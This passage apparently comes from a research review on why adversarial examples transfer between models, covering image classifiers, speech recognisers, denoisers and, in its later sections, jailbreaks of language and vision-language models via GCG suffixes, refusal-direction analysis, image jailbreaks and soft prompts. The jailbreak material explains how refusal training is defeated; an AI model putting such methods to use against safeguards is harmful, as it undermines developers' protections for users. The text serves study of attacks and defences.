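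Earlier, moving digits towards the other class's average fooled both kinds of model, but with the altered pixels this is no longer guaranteed. Those pixels average zero in both classes, so the shift doesn't change them and barely moves the picture in the direction that now most affects the quadratic model.

The protection is narrow, however. An attacker who makes both changes at once fools both models, and one who guesses that the target is quadratic can train a quadratic source. Tramèr and colleagues also point out that an attacker who can use queries to steal a close enough copy of the target can exploit any white-box weakness. They describe a thought experiment in which two models each see a different part of the input. Attacks on one shouldn't affect the other, but attacks computed on a model that sees the whole input should still fool both.

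This counterexample refutes the universal claim, but it depends on a perfect, hand-inserted cue that one of the two models cannot use. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset has such a property. Nakkiran used real pictures, but with an attack that no one seeking transfer would choose. These results prove that white-box failure and resistance to transferred attacks can coexist, but they don't show how often this happens.

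Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, worked under more normal conditions, with ordinary digits and attacks. They trained pairs of convolutional networks and found that the distance between two networks' weights had no relation to how well attacks transferred between them. The features that the two networks computed in a late layer were close to linear transformations of each other. When Wiedeman and Wang trained pairs with a penalty on this linear correlation between features, transfer fell considerably with little loss of accuracy, although the benefit shrank as the perturbations grew.

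So two accurate networks trained on real data can have fairly different weaknesses, but ordinary training doesn't tend to produce such pairs. This experiment also trained the source and target together, explicitly to make them different. A real attacker would train a source alone and would have no reason to make it unlike the target.

### Private weaknesses in ordinary attacks

Crawford and colleagues measured how often an ordinary attack exploits a weakness that only the source has. They attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with a targeted 100-step attack and ran each successful example through four siblings trained from other random starting weights. They then measured how far the perturbation moved the siblings' average prediction, and divided this by the typical distance between the siblings' predictions on real pictures of the original and target classes. A score of 1 means that the prediction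 moved as far as it would if, for example, a picture of a real cat were replaced with one of a real dog. A score near 0 means that the perturbation barely changed the prediction, and Crawford and colleagues call such examples bugs.

The table gives the share of successful examples with a score below 0.1. It also includes a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights that can be changed slightly without raising the loss much.

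| Budget | Accuracy left, ordinary training | Siblings barely notice | Accuracy left, SAM | Siblings barely notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks on the ordinary network fool only that network when the budget is tiny, but almost none do at 8/255. This resembles Liu and colleagues' finding on ImageNet that very small perturbations rarely transfer and large ones often do. Nakkiran's attack also used 8/255, so weaknesses specific to one network are plentiful at that size, but the ordinary attack doesn't target them. Crawford and colleagues think this is because useful features shape the loss most strongly during training, so the gradient tends to point along them.

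A high score does not guarantee transfer to a network with a different design, because the siblings all had the same architecture as the source. The table is also not evidence that bugs fail to transfer, because Crawford and colleagues identify bugs by their failure to transfer.

But they found an independent difference. They made targeted examples at 16/255, some with an ordinary attack and some with Nakkiran's method, and then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used to train the source. The ordinary examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for Nakkiran's, for which the source returned to the correct label in 85.7% of cases. An example made with Nakkiran's method seems to sit in a small pocket of error that almost any disturbance moves it out of, much like the hole that Liu and colleagues saw in VGG-16's region for the anemone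 fish.

The results for SAM suggest that a defender can remove many of these pockets without reducing the shared weaknesses. Crawford and colleagues estimated the smallest L∞ perturbation that fools a network when the attack uses gradients from its siblings. This perturbation averaged 0.013, about 3/255, for both the ordinary network and the SAM one, compared with 0.051, or 13/255, for an adversarially trained network. SAM therefore makes the network somewhat harder to attack with very small perturbations, but an attacker without its weights may be able to use a sibling as effectively as before.

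### Leftovers from the random start

Some weaknesses found in only one network may be parts of its starting weights that training never changed. Real pictures vary mainly in a small number of directions. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variation. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies the extreme case in which the data do not vary at all in the remaining directions.

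Each training step then changes a first-layer neuron's weights only along directions in which the data vary. The rest of its weights keep their random starting values. They have no effect on any real picture, so training has no reason to correct them, but an attacker can push the input in exactly those directions. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gradient there has a length of at least

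√(kℓ / 2md)

where ℓ of the d input directions are unused and k of the m neurons are active. With half the neurons active and 2,856 of 3,072 directions unused, this comes to about 0.48. If the gradient stayed constant, a picture with a score of 1 would flip after a move of about 2, while the picture itself has a length of about 55 in their scaling.

In the proof by Melamed and colleagues, the perturbation is a sum of the neurons' leftover weights, with signs that depend on the second layer. Another network would have different leftover weights, so its perturbation would be almost perpendicular to the first, as it is between fully random networks, and the perturbations should hardly transfer. This is an inference from their proof, since they studied fragility, not transfer.

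It is hard to say how much of this applies in practice. Real pictures vary a little in every direction, which gives training some chance to correct the leftover weights. The result about the gradient holds for any width, but the proof that a small perturbation flips the label requires ℓ to be much larger than m. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 pictures, the proof covers hidden layers of at most about eight neurons. The theory suggests starting from smaller weights or penalising large ones during training as a remedy, and some of the experiments indicate that this may also help deeper networks.

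### Private arrangements of shared features

Networks that learn the same features can also have different weaknesses if they store those features differently. Suppose a layer with two dimensions has to store "cat", "dog" and "grass", and one network puts "cat" at 0°, "dog" at 120° and "grass" at 90°. An attacker who adds one unit of "grass" raises the reading for "dog" by cos 30°, or 0.87, and leaves "cat" unchanged. If another network keeps the same directions for "cat" and "dog" but puts "grass" at 270°, the same perturbation lowers its reading for "dog" by 0.87.

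The best attack on a network depends only on the angles between its features. Stevinson and colleagues proved that two networks have identical best attacks if one's arrangement of features is a rotated or mirrored copy of the other's. They also derived the best attack from the arrangement alone, and the perturbations that gradient descent found in their small networks matched it with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This is why attacks in their experiments transferred best when correlations in the data forced the networks into the same arrangement.

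There is less evidence from full-sized networks. Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features, to estimate how many features were active in the last stage of a ResNet-18. An iterative attack activated 2.8 times as many as clean pictures did, while a one-step attack activated only 1.02 times as many. If the extra features interfere in ways specific to the source network, this would fit the old finding that iterative attacks transfer worse, but Gorton and Lewis didn't test transfer.

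Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) are cautious about the whole explanation in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Bereska and colleagues, who counted features differently from Gorton and Lewis, found that the number of features could rise rather than fall as robustness improved, depending on how hard the task was for the size of the network. Shi and colleagues conclude that overlapping features can cause fragility in controlled examples, but that nobody yet knows how common this is in ordinary deep networks.

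Different internals do not guarantee different weaknesses, either. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider two networks that compute exactly the same function but represent it differently inside, one being a rotated version of the other. Any adversarial input that fools one must fool the other, because their outputs always agree. A representation-space attack, which adds a perturbation directly to the internal activations, is another matter. If the rotation is random and the layer has H dimensions, the share of the damage that carries over has a typical size of

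√(2 / πH)

For a layer with 512 dimensions that is about 3.5%, and it is as likely to help the target as to harm it.

Gupta and colleagues saw a similar split in ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. Perturbations added to the images worked about as well on new networks as on the networks they were computed on, or slightly less well. Perturbations added to the activations succeeded on the source networks but largely failed on others, except that some added at the first layer transferred. The image result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the smallest budget was 0.25, which is 64/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and changes that large would probably transfer between most networks. The failure of the activation perturbations is stronger evidence, because even a very large budget did not make them transfer.

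## Speech recognition, where targeted attacks rarely transfer

A speech recogniser can output any sentence, so making it output one particular sentence is a far narrower goal than making an image classifier output a particular label. An attacker who has the recogniser's weights can usually still do it. Most attempts without the weights have failed, even when attackers computed the attack on a recogniser trained in exactly the same way as the target. Attacks that only need to make the transcript wrong transfer much better.

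### From sound to sentence

*SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, describes a typical system, which first cuts the recording into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds. A fixed formula then turns each frame into a short list of numbers, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe the frame's energy at different pitches on a scale that imitates human hearing. A neural network gives every frame a probability for each character. This network is often recurrent, meaning it carries information forward from earlier frames. Finally, a decoder searches for the most likely text and merges repeated characters, so that "ccaaatt" becomes "cat".

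An attacker changes the samples of a recording much as one would change the pixels of an image. For untargeted attacks, which only have to damage the transcript, the usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Extra words can push this above 100%. Many papers give the size of a perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 20 dB the perturbation has a hundredth of the recording's energy, and at 30 dB a thousandth.

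### Identical training, no transfer

Abdullah and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser, changing only the random seed. They picked 98 clips that every copy transcribed correctly and altered them to make a copy output one of 11 phrases, such as "open the door" or "transfer money to my account". This gave 17,243 examples that worked on their source. None made another copy output the chosen phrase or even include it among its ten most likely transcriptions. A second attack, projected gradient descent, produced 239,968 examples in which the source was over 90% confident, and none of those transferred either.

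Attacks also failed to transfer between copies trained with the same seed. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to the graphics processors used for training. These chips add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run, and they round after each addition, so the order affects the result. At the precision common in training, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes to 1. Most such differences are far smaller, but each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so over thousands of steps the differences can grow until two copies have noticeably different decision boundaries.

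This explains how the copies came to differ, but not why the difference mattered so much. Researchers train image classifiers on the same hardware, usually with different seeds as well, yet attacks often transfer between them.

Some attacks did transfer when they aimed for only a small change in the transcription. Abdullah and colleagues targeted each clip's second most likely transcription, which might change "Mary had a little lamb" to "Mary belittled a lamb". Of these examples, 6.5% of the low-distortion ones and 40% of the high-distortion ones transferred. For the third most likely transcription, the rates were 3% and 31%. The copies' boundaries are therefore similar close to the original recording, and pushing an example well past the source network's boundary helps it transfer, as it does with images.

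### Which parts of the recogniser matter

In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues investigated why targeted attacks rarely transfer by changing one part of a recogniser at a time. They could not use DeepSpeech, because its transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they changed. Instead, they built a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 weights, for one-second recordings of the digits one to nine. They trained five copies with the same seed and made 4,050 targeted examples, each with over 99% confidence on its source copy. On average, 42% of the examples made another copy output the attacker's digit.

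| Change to the small recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Learned layers replace the MFCCs | 60% |
| A convolutional layer replaces the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording, not a character per frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four digits per recording instead of one | 4% |
| Pictures of handwritten digits instead of sound | 19% |

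Abdullah and colleagues think that the MFCCs block transfer by discarding fine detail, which gives the network smoother boundaries. Without MFCCs, transfer fell from 65% after 50 attack steps to 57% after 500, possibly because the attack overfitted to its source, while with them the number of steps made no difference. Their explanation seems to conflict with Demontis and colleagues' finding that smoother source models give better transfer. But here the source and the target both use MFCCs, which may protect the target more than they help the attacker.

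The effect of the recurrent layer is larger, and its cause is less clear. One plausible reason is that a recurrent network's output for each frame depends on all the frames before it, so a small difference between two copies early in a recording can affect every later output.

In the last row, pictures transferred less than half as often as sound through the same recogniser, which suggests that sound is not inherently resistant. The test is strange, though, because the researchers had to flatten each picture into a single line of pixels and pass it through a formula designed for pitch. Targeted attacks between ordinary image networks of about the same size, trained on handwritten digits, transferred every time.

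All of these rates favour the attacker, because the attack penalised large perturbations but did not limit their size. In the two conditions with longer outputs or more words, the copies agreed with each other slightly less often on unmodified recordings (86% to 87%, compared with 92%), which probably explains a little of the drop. Removing one obstacle does not help if the others remain. When Abdullah and colleagues trained full-sized recognisers without a recurrent layer, but on recordings with a large vocabulary and long sentences, no example transferred.

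### Why a long output is hard to carry over

If each digit transferred independently 42% of the time, all four would transfer 0.42⁴, or 3.1%, of the time, which is close to the measured rate of 4%. At the same rate per word, a 15-word sentence would transfer about twice in a million attempts.

Length cannot be the whole explanation. The survey included 2,253 examples aimed at "open the door". At 42% per word, about 167 of them should have transferred to any given copy, and even at the 19% measured with 30 words there should have been about 15. A full recogniser has to choose among hundreds of thousands of words, so the rate per word is presumably much lower still. (The 2,253 examples came from only 98 clips, so they are not independent trials.)

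Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, explain the effect in terms of shared features. The more exact the attacker's goal, the more of the source network's features the attack relies on, and it transfers only if the target network shares nearly all of them.

They tested this on images by making the attacker's goal more specific. The attacker chose a CIFAR-10 network's top label, then also its second most likely label, its third, and so on. With only the top label fixed, over 30% of attacks transferred. As the list grew, the rate fell to about 10%, which they describe as chance level, while white-box success stayed above 95%. They also made a speech attack less specific, requiring only that five small recognisers put the word "But" in front of the correct transcript. This attack transferred 18% of the time on average, compared with 0% for whole phrases in the survey.

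### Overfitted attacks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, dispute the claim that recognisers are inherently resistant. They think the survey's attacks failed to transfer more because they were overfitted to DeepSpeech than because the models differ. For example, an attack can make DeepSpeech output "weather" from a 120-millisecond sound, which is too short for anyone to say the word easily. Another recogniser may divide the sound among the characters differently, so it is unlikely to give the same output.

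Chen and colleagues used one of the survey's two attacks on an early version of DeepSpeech, but added random noise while computing the perturbation so that the attack would still work under small disturbances. They hid each phrase in a two-second clip of a song. Five of their ten phrases transferred to at least one other system. "Turn off the light" failed on two later versions of DeepSpeech, but 87 of its 92 examples worked on Microsoft's commercial service, whose design and training data the researchers did not know.

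The evidence is weaker than those counts suggest, because the 92 examples are successive versions of a single attack on one clip. Chen and colleagues also counted a success if the phrase appeared anywhere among DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcriptions, or Microsoft's five. This looser criterion cannot explain the whole disagreement with the survey, which found no target phrases in the top ten either. Loudness may explain more of it. The signal-to-noise ratios ran from about 4 to 12 dB, so the perturbations had between 6% and 41% of the song's energy. A sound that loud could come close to real speech, and any good recogniser would correctly transcribe a plain recording of someone saying "turn off the light". The experiment shows that differently trained recognisers can share a targeted weakness, but it provides little evidence about quiet perturbations.

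### Recognisers that learn from unlabelled speech

Olivier and colleagues did get targeted transfer with quiet perturbations, at about 30 dB. They attacked self-supervised recognisers, which learn from unlabelled recordings, typically by predicting hidden parts of them, before learning to transcribe. They computed each perturbation jointly on two such recognisers, wav2vec2 and HuBERT, and used a third to decide which version to keep. They then tested the perturbed versions of 85 clips on 12 other recognisers.

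The table gives the share of the attacker's target words that the network transcribed correctly, and the word error rate (capped at 100%) against what the speaker said.

| Recognisers attacked | Number | Attacker's words correct | Error on the true words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, pretrained on the same kind of audiobook recordings | 6 | 50–81% | 100% |
| Self-supervised, pretrained wholly or partly on other recordings | 2 | 20–22% | 100% |
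| Not self-supervised | 4 | 6–8% | 63–91% |

These scores give credit for partly correct sentences, which the survey would have counted as failures, but 81% is still far from zero. The last row also shows how different the two goals are, because perturbations that made the four other recognisers output almost none of the attacker's words still ruined most of their transcripts.

The 12 recognisers differ in many ways, so Olivier and colleagues also compared versions of wav2vec2 with and without pretraining. Attacks computed on well-trained, pretrained versions made other pretrained versions output roughly 25% to 47% of the attacker's characters correctly, but the figure was only about 11% or less for versions without pretraining. Attacks computed on the versions without pretraining achieved 2% to 4% on the pretrained ones. The versions without pretraining were also less accurate, which could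 have explained the difference. But pretrained versions that had seen only one or ten hours of labelled speech were no more accurate than those without pretraining, and they were still easy to attack.

Olivier and colleagues argue that two networks can learn to transcribe speech well from rather different cues, because speech is so redundant that people can follow it with most frequencies filtered out. Predicting hidden stretches of sound requires a network to learn nearly everything about the signal, so two networks trained to do it should differ less. They did not measure how much the networks' cues overlap. Shared pretraining data clearly contributes to transfer as well, given how much the rate fell for the two recognisers pretrained on other recordings.

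Chen and colleagues were also partly right about overfitting. Olivier and colleagues computed their attack with dropout on, so random parts of the source network were disabled at each step. When they switched dropout off, the attack succeeded faster on the source but stopped transferring. Attacks computed with dropout still failed to transfer between recognisers without pretraining, so dropout alone was not enough for transfer.

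### Spoiling the transcript

The most recent results on modern recognisers mainly concern disruption. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, still describe most audio examples as failing to transfer. They report better transfer on three recognisers when they steer the perturbation towards low-level properties of speech that many models represent.

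Three papers from 2026 tested only untargeted attacks. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues) attacks live speech. A language model predicts what the speaker will say next, and a generator uses the prediction to prepare three seconds of noise at 20 dB. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues) changes the features that a speech model extracts from a clip, then rebuilds the sound from them. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues) considers a company that fine-tunes a public recogniser and keeps the new weights secret. It computes perturbations at 27 dB on the public version and tries them on the private one.

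| Paper | Source | Target | Word error on source | Word error on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | wav2vec2 | HuBERT | 35.6% | 19.1% |
| Xie and colleagues | wav2vec2 | Whisper-small | 35.6% | About 4–5.5% |
| Liao and colleagues | Whisper-small | Whisper-large | 75.4% | 53.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | Whisper-small | HuBERT | 75.4% | 39.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Whisper-small | wav2vec2 | 75.4% | 42.1% |
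| Nafez and colleagues | Four public recognisers | Fine-tuned versions | 136% (average) | 92.6% (average) |

The error rates can't be compared between papers, because the attacks have different limits and Xie and colleagues disturb only part of each recording. Within each paper, disruption transfers best between closely related recognisers.

The perturbations from wav2vec2 had almost no effect on Whisper, a recogniser from OpenAI that made about 4% errors without any attack. Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper can use the surrounding words to override a damaged stretch of sound. It also takes a chart of frequencies over time as input, whereas wav2vec2 and HuBERT take the raw waveform. In the other direction, Liao and colleagues found that most ordinary waveform attacks computed on Whisper-small had little effect on HuBERT and wav2vec2. Their own attack did transfer, but it rebuilds the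 clip from its features, which itself alters the sound and may cause some of the errors.

Fine-tuning gives very little protection. In Nafez and colleagues' tests on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, the private fine-tuned versions had error rates of 16.4% on clean speech and 92.6% under attack. They remained vulnerable after as much as 1,000 hours of fine-tuning. The survey's one example of a gradient attack that transferred fits this result. The attack went from Kaldi, an open-source recogniser, to the commercial service iFlytek, and the survey's explanation was that iFlytek had probably fine-tuned a version of Kaldi.

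Under attack, Whisper sometimes produced fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one case, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a credit for volunteer subtitlers. This counts as an untargeted success because the attacker had not chosen that text, but someone reading only the transcript would see no sign that anything had gone wrong.

### Speech denoisers

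Denoisers, which remove background noise from calls and recordings, output sound instead of text. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, attacked four of them with perturbations designed so that the recording would mask them. With access to the weights, they could make all four output gibberish, though less reliably for one whose gradients became too large to use. In a listening test of the other three models, fifteen audio and multimedia researchers understood almost none of the output. When asked to tell attacked recordings from clean ones, they were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

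Targeted attacks were much less convincing, even when the attacker had the denoisers' weights. By automatic measures of intelligibility, the denoisers seemed to be producing the attacker's sentence, but listeners could barely hear it.

For denoisers, even disruption failed to transfer between different designs. Perturbations computed on some versions of one denoiser, Demucs, did slight damage to another version, far less than a white-box attack. Schwarzer and colleagues find little reassurance in this, because anyone can download the weights of all four models, and an attacker whose target runs one of them unchanged does not need transfer.

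## Language models attacked through text and through images

A chatbot can output as many different sentences as a speech recogniser can, but an attacker rarely needs a particular one. Attackers usually want the model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse, and many answers would do. An input that achieves this is called a jailbreak. Text jailbreaks sometimes transfer to other models. Images computed as jailbreaks have mostly failed to transfer, although images that make a model misdescribe what they show can fool even commercial systems.

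### Text suffixes

An attacker can't change a word slightly, as they can a pixel. The standard method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), instead adds a short suffix to the request and uses the source model's gradients to choose the suffix's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The suffix usually looks like nonsense. GCG has no perturbation budget like ε, because the attacker is normally the user and doesn't need to hide the suffix.

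Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They computed suffixes on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and found that some also worked on commercial chatbots. Gupta and colleagues describe the effect of a suffix computed on Vicuna, an open chatbot, as a rise of around 24% in a harmfulness score on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. But their own scores came from a judge model released in 2025, so the 24% can't be on quite the same scale. All four target models are also long out of date.

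*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested transfer between 13 open models and found it inconsistent. Models trained for safety by preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers, were extremely hard to jailbreak even with suffixes computed directly on them. Models trained for safety only by fine-tuning on examples of good answers were much less robust.

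The two papers are compatible. Zou and colleagues showed that some suffixes work on some models they were not computed on, while Meade and colleagues showed that an attacker can't rely on this transfer. GCG mostly failed on the preference-trained models in both the white-box and transferred settings, so they don't illustrate the gap between the two. These models may still have jailbreaks that a search over tokens doesn't find.

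### What makes a suffix transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, computed 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four open models, or 10,000 suffixes per model. They used another language model to label whether the answers were harmful, and its labels matched people's 98.65% of the time.

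Transfer varied even between requests to the same model. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A few suffixes failed on the request they were computed for but worked on others. Qwen 2.5 was the most vulnerable to suffixes computed for a different request, and Llama 3.2 was far less so.

Suffixes computed on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse. Ball and colleagues describe Llama as the more aligned of the two models. A plausible reason for the difference is that a suffix strong enough to overcome firm refusals can also overcome weaker ones.

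They explain much of the variation with a "refusal direction", which earlier researchers had found in language models' activations. To compute it, one averages a model's activations over harmful requests, does the same for harmless ones, and subtracts the second average from the first. Adding the resulting vector v to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often. If a is the activation vector for a request alone and a′ is the vector for the request with a suffix, the suffix's push is

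push = a · v − a′ · v

If a suffix lowers a request's reading along v from 5 to 1, its push is 4. Suffixes with a larger push transferred more often, and requests with a lower initial reading were easier to jailbreak. The initial reading is like the margin in the linear scorers, and the push is like the attacker's step. Movement perpendicular to v mattered less, and its effect differed between models.

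Similarity in meaning between two requests poorly predicted whether a suffix that worked on one would also work on the other. It explained less than 5% of the variance on every language model tested, while the full statistical model, which also allowed for differences between individual requests and suffixes, explained 61% to 79%. These are correlations, but Ball and colleagues also used their findings to raise the success rates of existing attacks.

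Each model has its own refusal direction in its own activations. The same suffix can still push two models away from refusal because each model turns the words into activations in its own way, and the attacker doesn't have to know how the second model does this.

### Images meant to defeat refusals

A vision-language model takes a picture and text as input and outputs text. In one common design, a vision encoder turns the picture into a list of feature vectors. A small network called the projector then converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words.

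Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 open models of this design. They used the existing Prismatic collection, whose models differ in encoder, language model and training data, and added 18 models of their own, built on newer language models. For each attack, they optimised a single 512 by 512 image to make the source answer a whole set of harmful requests. They started from random noise or a photograph and set no limit on how much the pixels could change. Claude 3 Opus then rated how harmful and useful the answers to new requests were, and the researchers converted its ratings to a 0–100% scale.

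The attack worked on all 30 models attacked individually, usually in fewer than 500 steps. Safety training of the language model made no difference. But images made to attack one model had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model.

Images computed on several classifiers at once usually transfer better to other classifiers, so Schaeffer and colleagues also computed images on three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, which suggests that requiring an image to work on all eight did little to narrow the choice of image.

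### Transfer between close relatives

Schaeffer and colleagues did find transfer when the source and target were nearly the same model. Their four Prismatic models started from identical weights. One was trained on a basic dataset, and the other three on the same data plus more. An image computed on the first model raised the other three models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, while the first model's own score reached about 87.5%.

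Another test involved computing an adversarial image on a model after one pass through its training data and trying it on later versions of the same model. The image became less effective as training continued. After three passes, the score was about 40%, compared with 30% without an attack.

A small change in the training procedure prevented transfer. The source model's projector and language model were trained together from the start, while the target's projector was first trained alone. The image had no effect on the target, even though the two models had the same encoder, language model and starting weights. An image computed on eight closely related models also failed on this target, but images computed this way came close to the maximum score on the other targets.

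An attacker could therefore succeed against a model if many related models have been published. But Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't define "highly similar" precisely, so an attacker would have trouble knowing in advance whether the available models are similar enough.

### How much the failure proves

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image attacks fail to transfer because the attacker has so many possible images to choose from. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible versions, whereas a 512 by 512 colour image has about 10 to the power of 1.9 million. The search can therefore easily find an image that exploits quirks of the source model.

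This can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on image classifiers also adjust more than 100,000 numbers and often transfer. The number of adjustable values may matter more when the attack has a complex goal. An image that defeats refusals has to change the answers to many different requests, while an untargeted attack on a classifier only has to change one label.

The optimisation method is a more serious limitation. Schaeffer and colleagues used a plain iterative attack and, apart from attacking models in groups, didn't try techniques designed to improve transfer. Such techniques have greatly raised transfer rates on classifiers. Schaeffer and colleagues say that a different optimisation method might have changed their findings, and they don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks don't exist.

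Niu and colleagues (2024) had already reported that images computed on three versions of MiniGPT-4 jailbroke several other open models. Schaeffer and colleagues question how they counted successes. Niu and colleagues counted any answer that didn't begin with a standard refusal phrase, so nonsense could count as a success, and they didn't report how often the models complied without an attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave one of the target models the request from a published example without the image, it produced almost the same harmful answer as in the example. Their criticism casts doubt on the reported transfer rates but doesn't prove that every image failed.

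### Why internal perturbations don't carry over

Gupta and colleagues offer a more general explanation of why text attacks transfer and these image attacks don't. It builds on the earlier case of two networks that compute the same function, one with rotated activations. In that case, a change to the input transfers fully, but a change to the activations mostly doesn't.

Suppose network A computes the score w_A · φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of H activations and w_A is a weight vector. Network B's activations are a rotated copy of A's, and its weight vector w_B is w_A rotated in the same way. Rotating two vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged, so B gives every input the same score as A.

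Now suppose the attacker adds a vector δ of length ε directly to the activations. The best choice for A points along w_A:

δ = ε w_A / ‖w_A‖

change in A's score = w_A · δ = ε‖w_A‖

change in B's score = w_B · δ = ε‖w_A‖ cos θ

Here θ is the angle between w_A and w_B. The last line uses ‖w_B‖ = ‖w_A‖, which holds because rotation preserves length. The fraction of the effect that transfers is cos θ.

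For example, suppose A has two activations with weights (2, 0), and B's weights are A's rotated by 60°, which gives (1, 1.73). Adding (1, 0) to the activations raises A's score by 2 and B's by 1. If the rotation is 90°, B's score doesn't change, and if the rotation is larger, B's score falls.

Real layers have thousands of activations. If the rotation is random, w_B is equally likely to point in any direction, and cos θ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/H. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√H. When H is large its distribution is close to a bell curve, for which the average absolute value is √(2/π) standard deviations. This gives

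average size of cos θ ≈ √(2 / πH)

For H = 4,096, a common size in language models with 7 or 8 billion weights, this is 1.2%. Gupta and colleagues also show that the chance of |cos θ| reaching t is at most 2e^(−(H−1)t²/2). At this size, the chance that at least 10% of the effect carries over, in either direction, is therefore less than three in a billion.

This cosine differs from the gradient alignment in Demontis and colleagues' formula, which compares gradients with respect to the input instead of the activations. When networks are trained on the same task, there is some reason to expect their input gradients to align, but their internal coordinates need not match.

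The proof assumes that two networks compute exactly the same function and differ by a perfectly random rotation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks never meet either condition, so they tested the idea on several kinds of model.

### Tests of the explanation

| Models | Perturbation | Result on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ResNet-18 image classifiers | Added to the image | As effective as on the source, or slightly less |
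| The same classifiers | Added to the activations | Mostly failed |
| Eight separately developed language models | Vectors placed before the request | Mostly failed |
| Thirteen fine-tuned versions of one language model | Vectors placed before the request | Often as effective as on the source |
| Sixteen vision-language models | Text suffix | 0% to 100% success |
| Vision-language models | Added after the projector | Transferred |

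For the classifiers, Gupta and colleagues computed one perturbation for 20 pictures of the same class, aimed at a single wrong class. The budgets were large enough to make transfer unsurprising if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, but the paper doesn't give the pixel scale. If the researchers first divided the pixel values by their standard deviation, as is common with CIFAR-10, the smallest budget would be about 16/255, and the successful transfer in the first row would be much stronger evidence.

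Gupta and colleagues attacked language models with "soft prompts", lists of vectors that replace the embeddings a model uses for words. These vectors don't have to correspond to any words. The researchers optimised 80 of them on one model and tried them on others whose embeddings had the same number of dimensions, repeating the attack five times per model. Results on the model they were optimised on varied a lot between repetitions, but even the soft prompts that worked well there rarely made another model's answers more harmful.

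Soft prompts did transfer consistently between closely related models, often with no loss of effect. Gupta and colleagues tested 13 such models, consisting of a Llama 3 model and versions saved while fine-tuning it on three different datasets. In the fifth layer, activations for the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 between any two of the 13 models, compared with less than 0.05 between separately developed models. This fits the derivation well, since a cosine near 1 means the models use nearly the same internal coordinates.

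The paper also compares the models using CKA, a measure that ignores rotations. CKA was above 0.99 for the related models but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for the separately developed ones. Some of those models therefore seemed to arrange their activations in much the same pattern but in different coordinates, as the derivation assumes. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the paper's formula leaves out the usual step of subtracting the average activation, and a large shared average can push the score towards 1.

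Fine-tuning doesn't always leave a model vulnerable to attacks computed on the original. *Snare* (2026) tests a defence that fine-tunes models specifically to disrupt suffix searches, and reports that suffixes computed on the original models never worked on the defended versions.

Gupta and colleagues computed GCG suffixes on two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others from the family that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. A single suffix could succeed every time on one target and never on another. Success was generally higher when the target had the same language model as the sources, while the vision encoder made little difference. The models received no image, so this was in effect a test of their language models. Schaeffer and colleagues' images, by contrast, failed to transfer even between models with the same language model.

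### Images as internal perturbations

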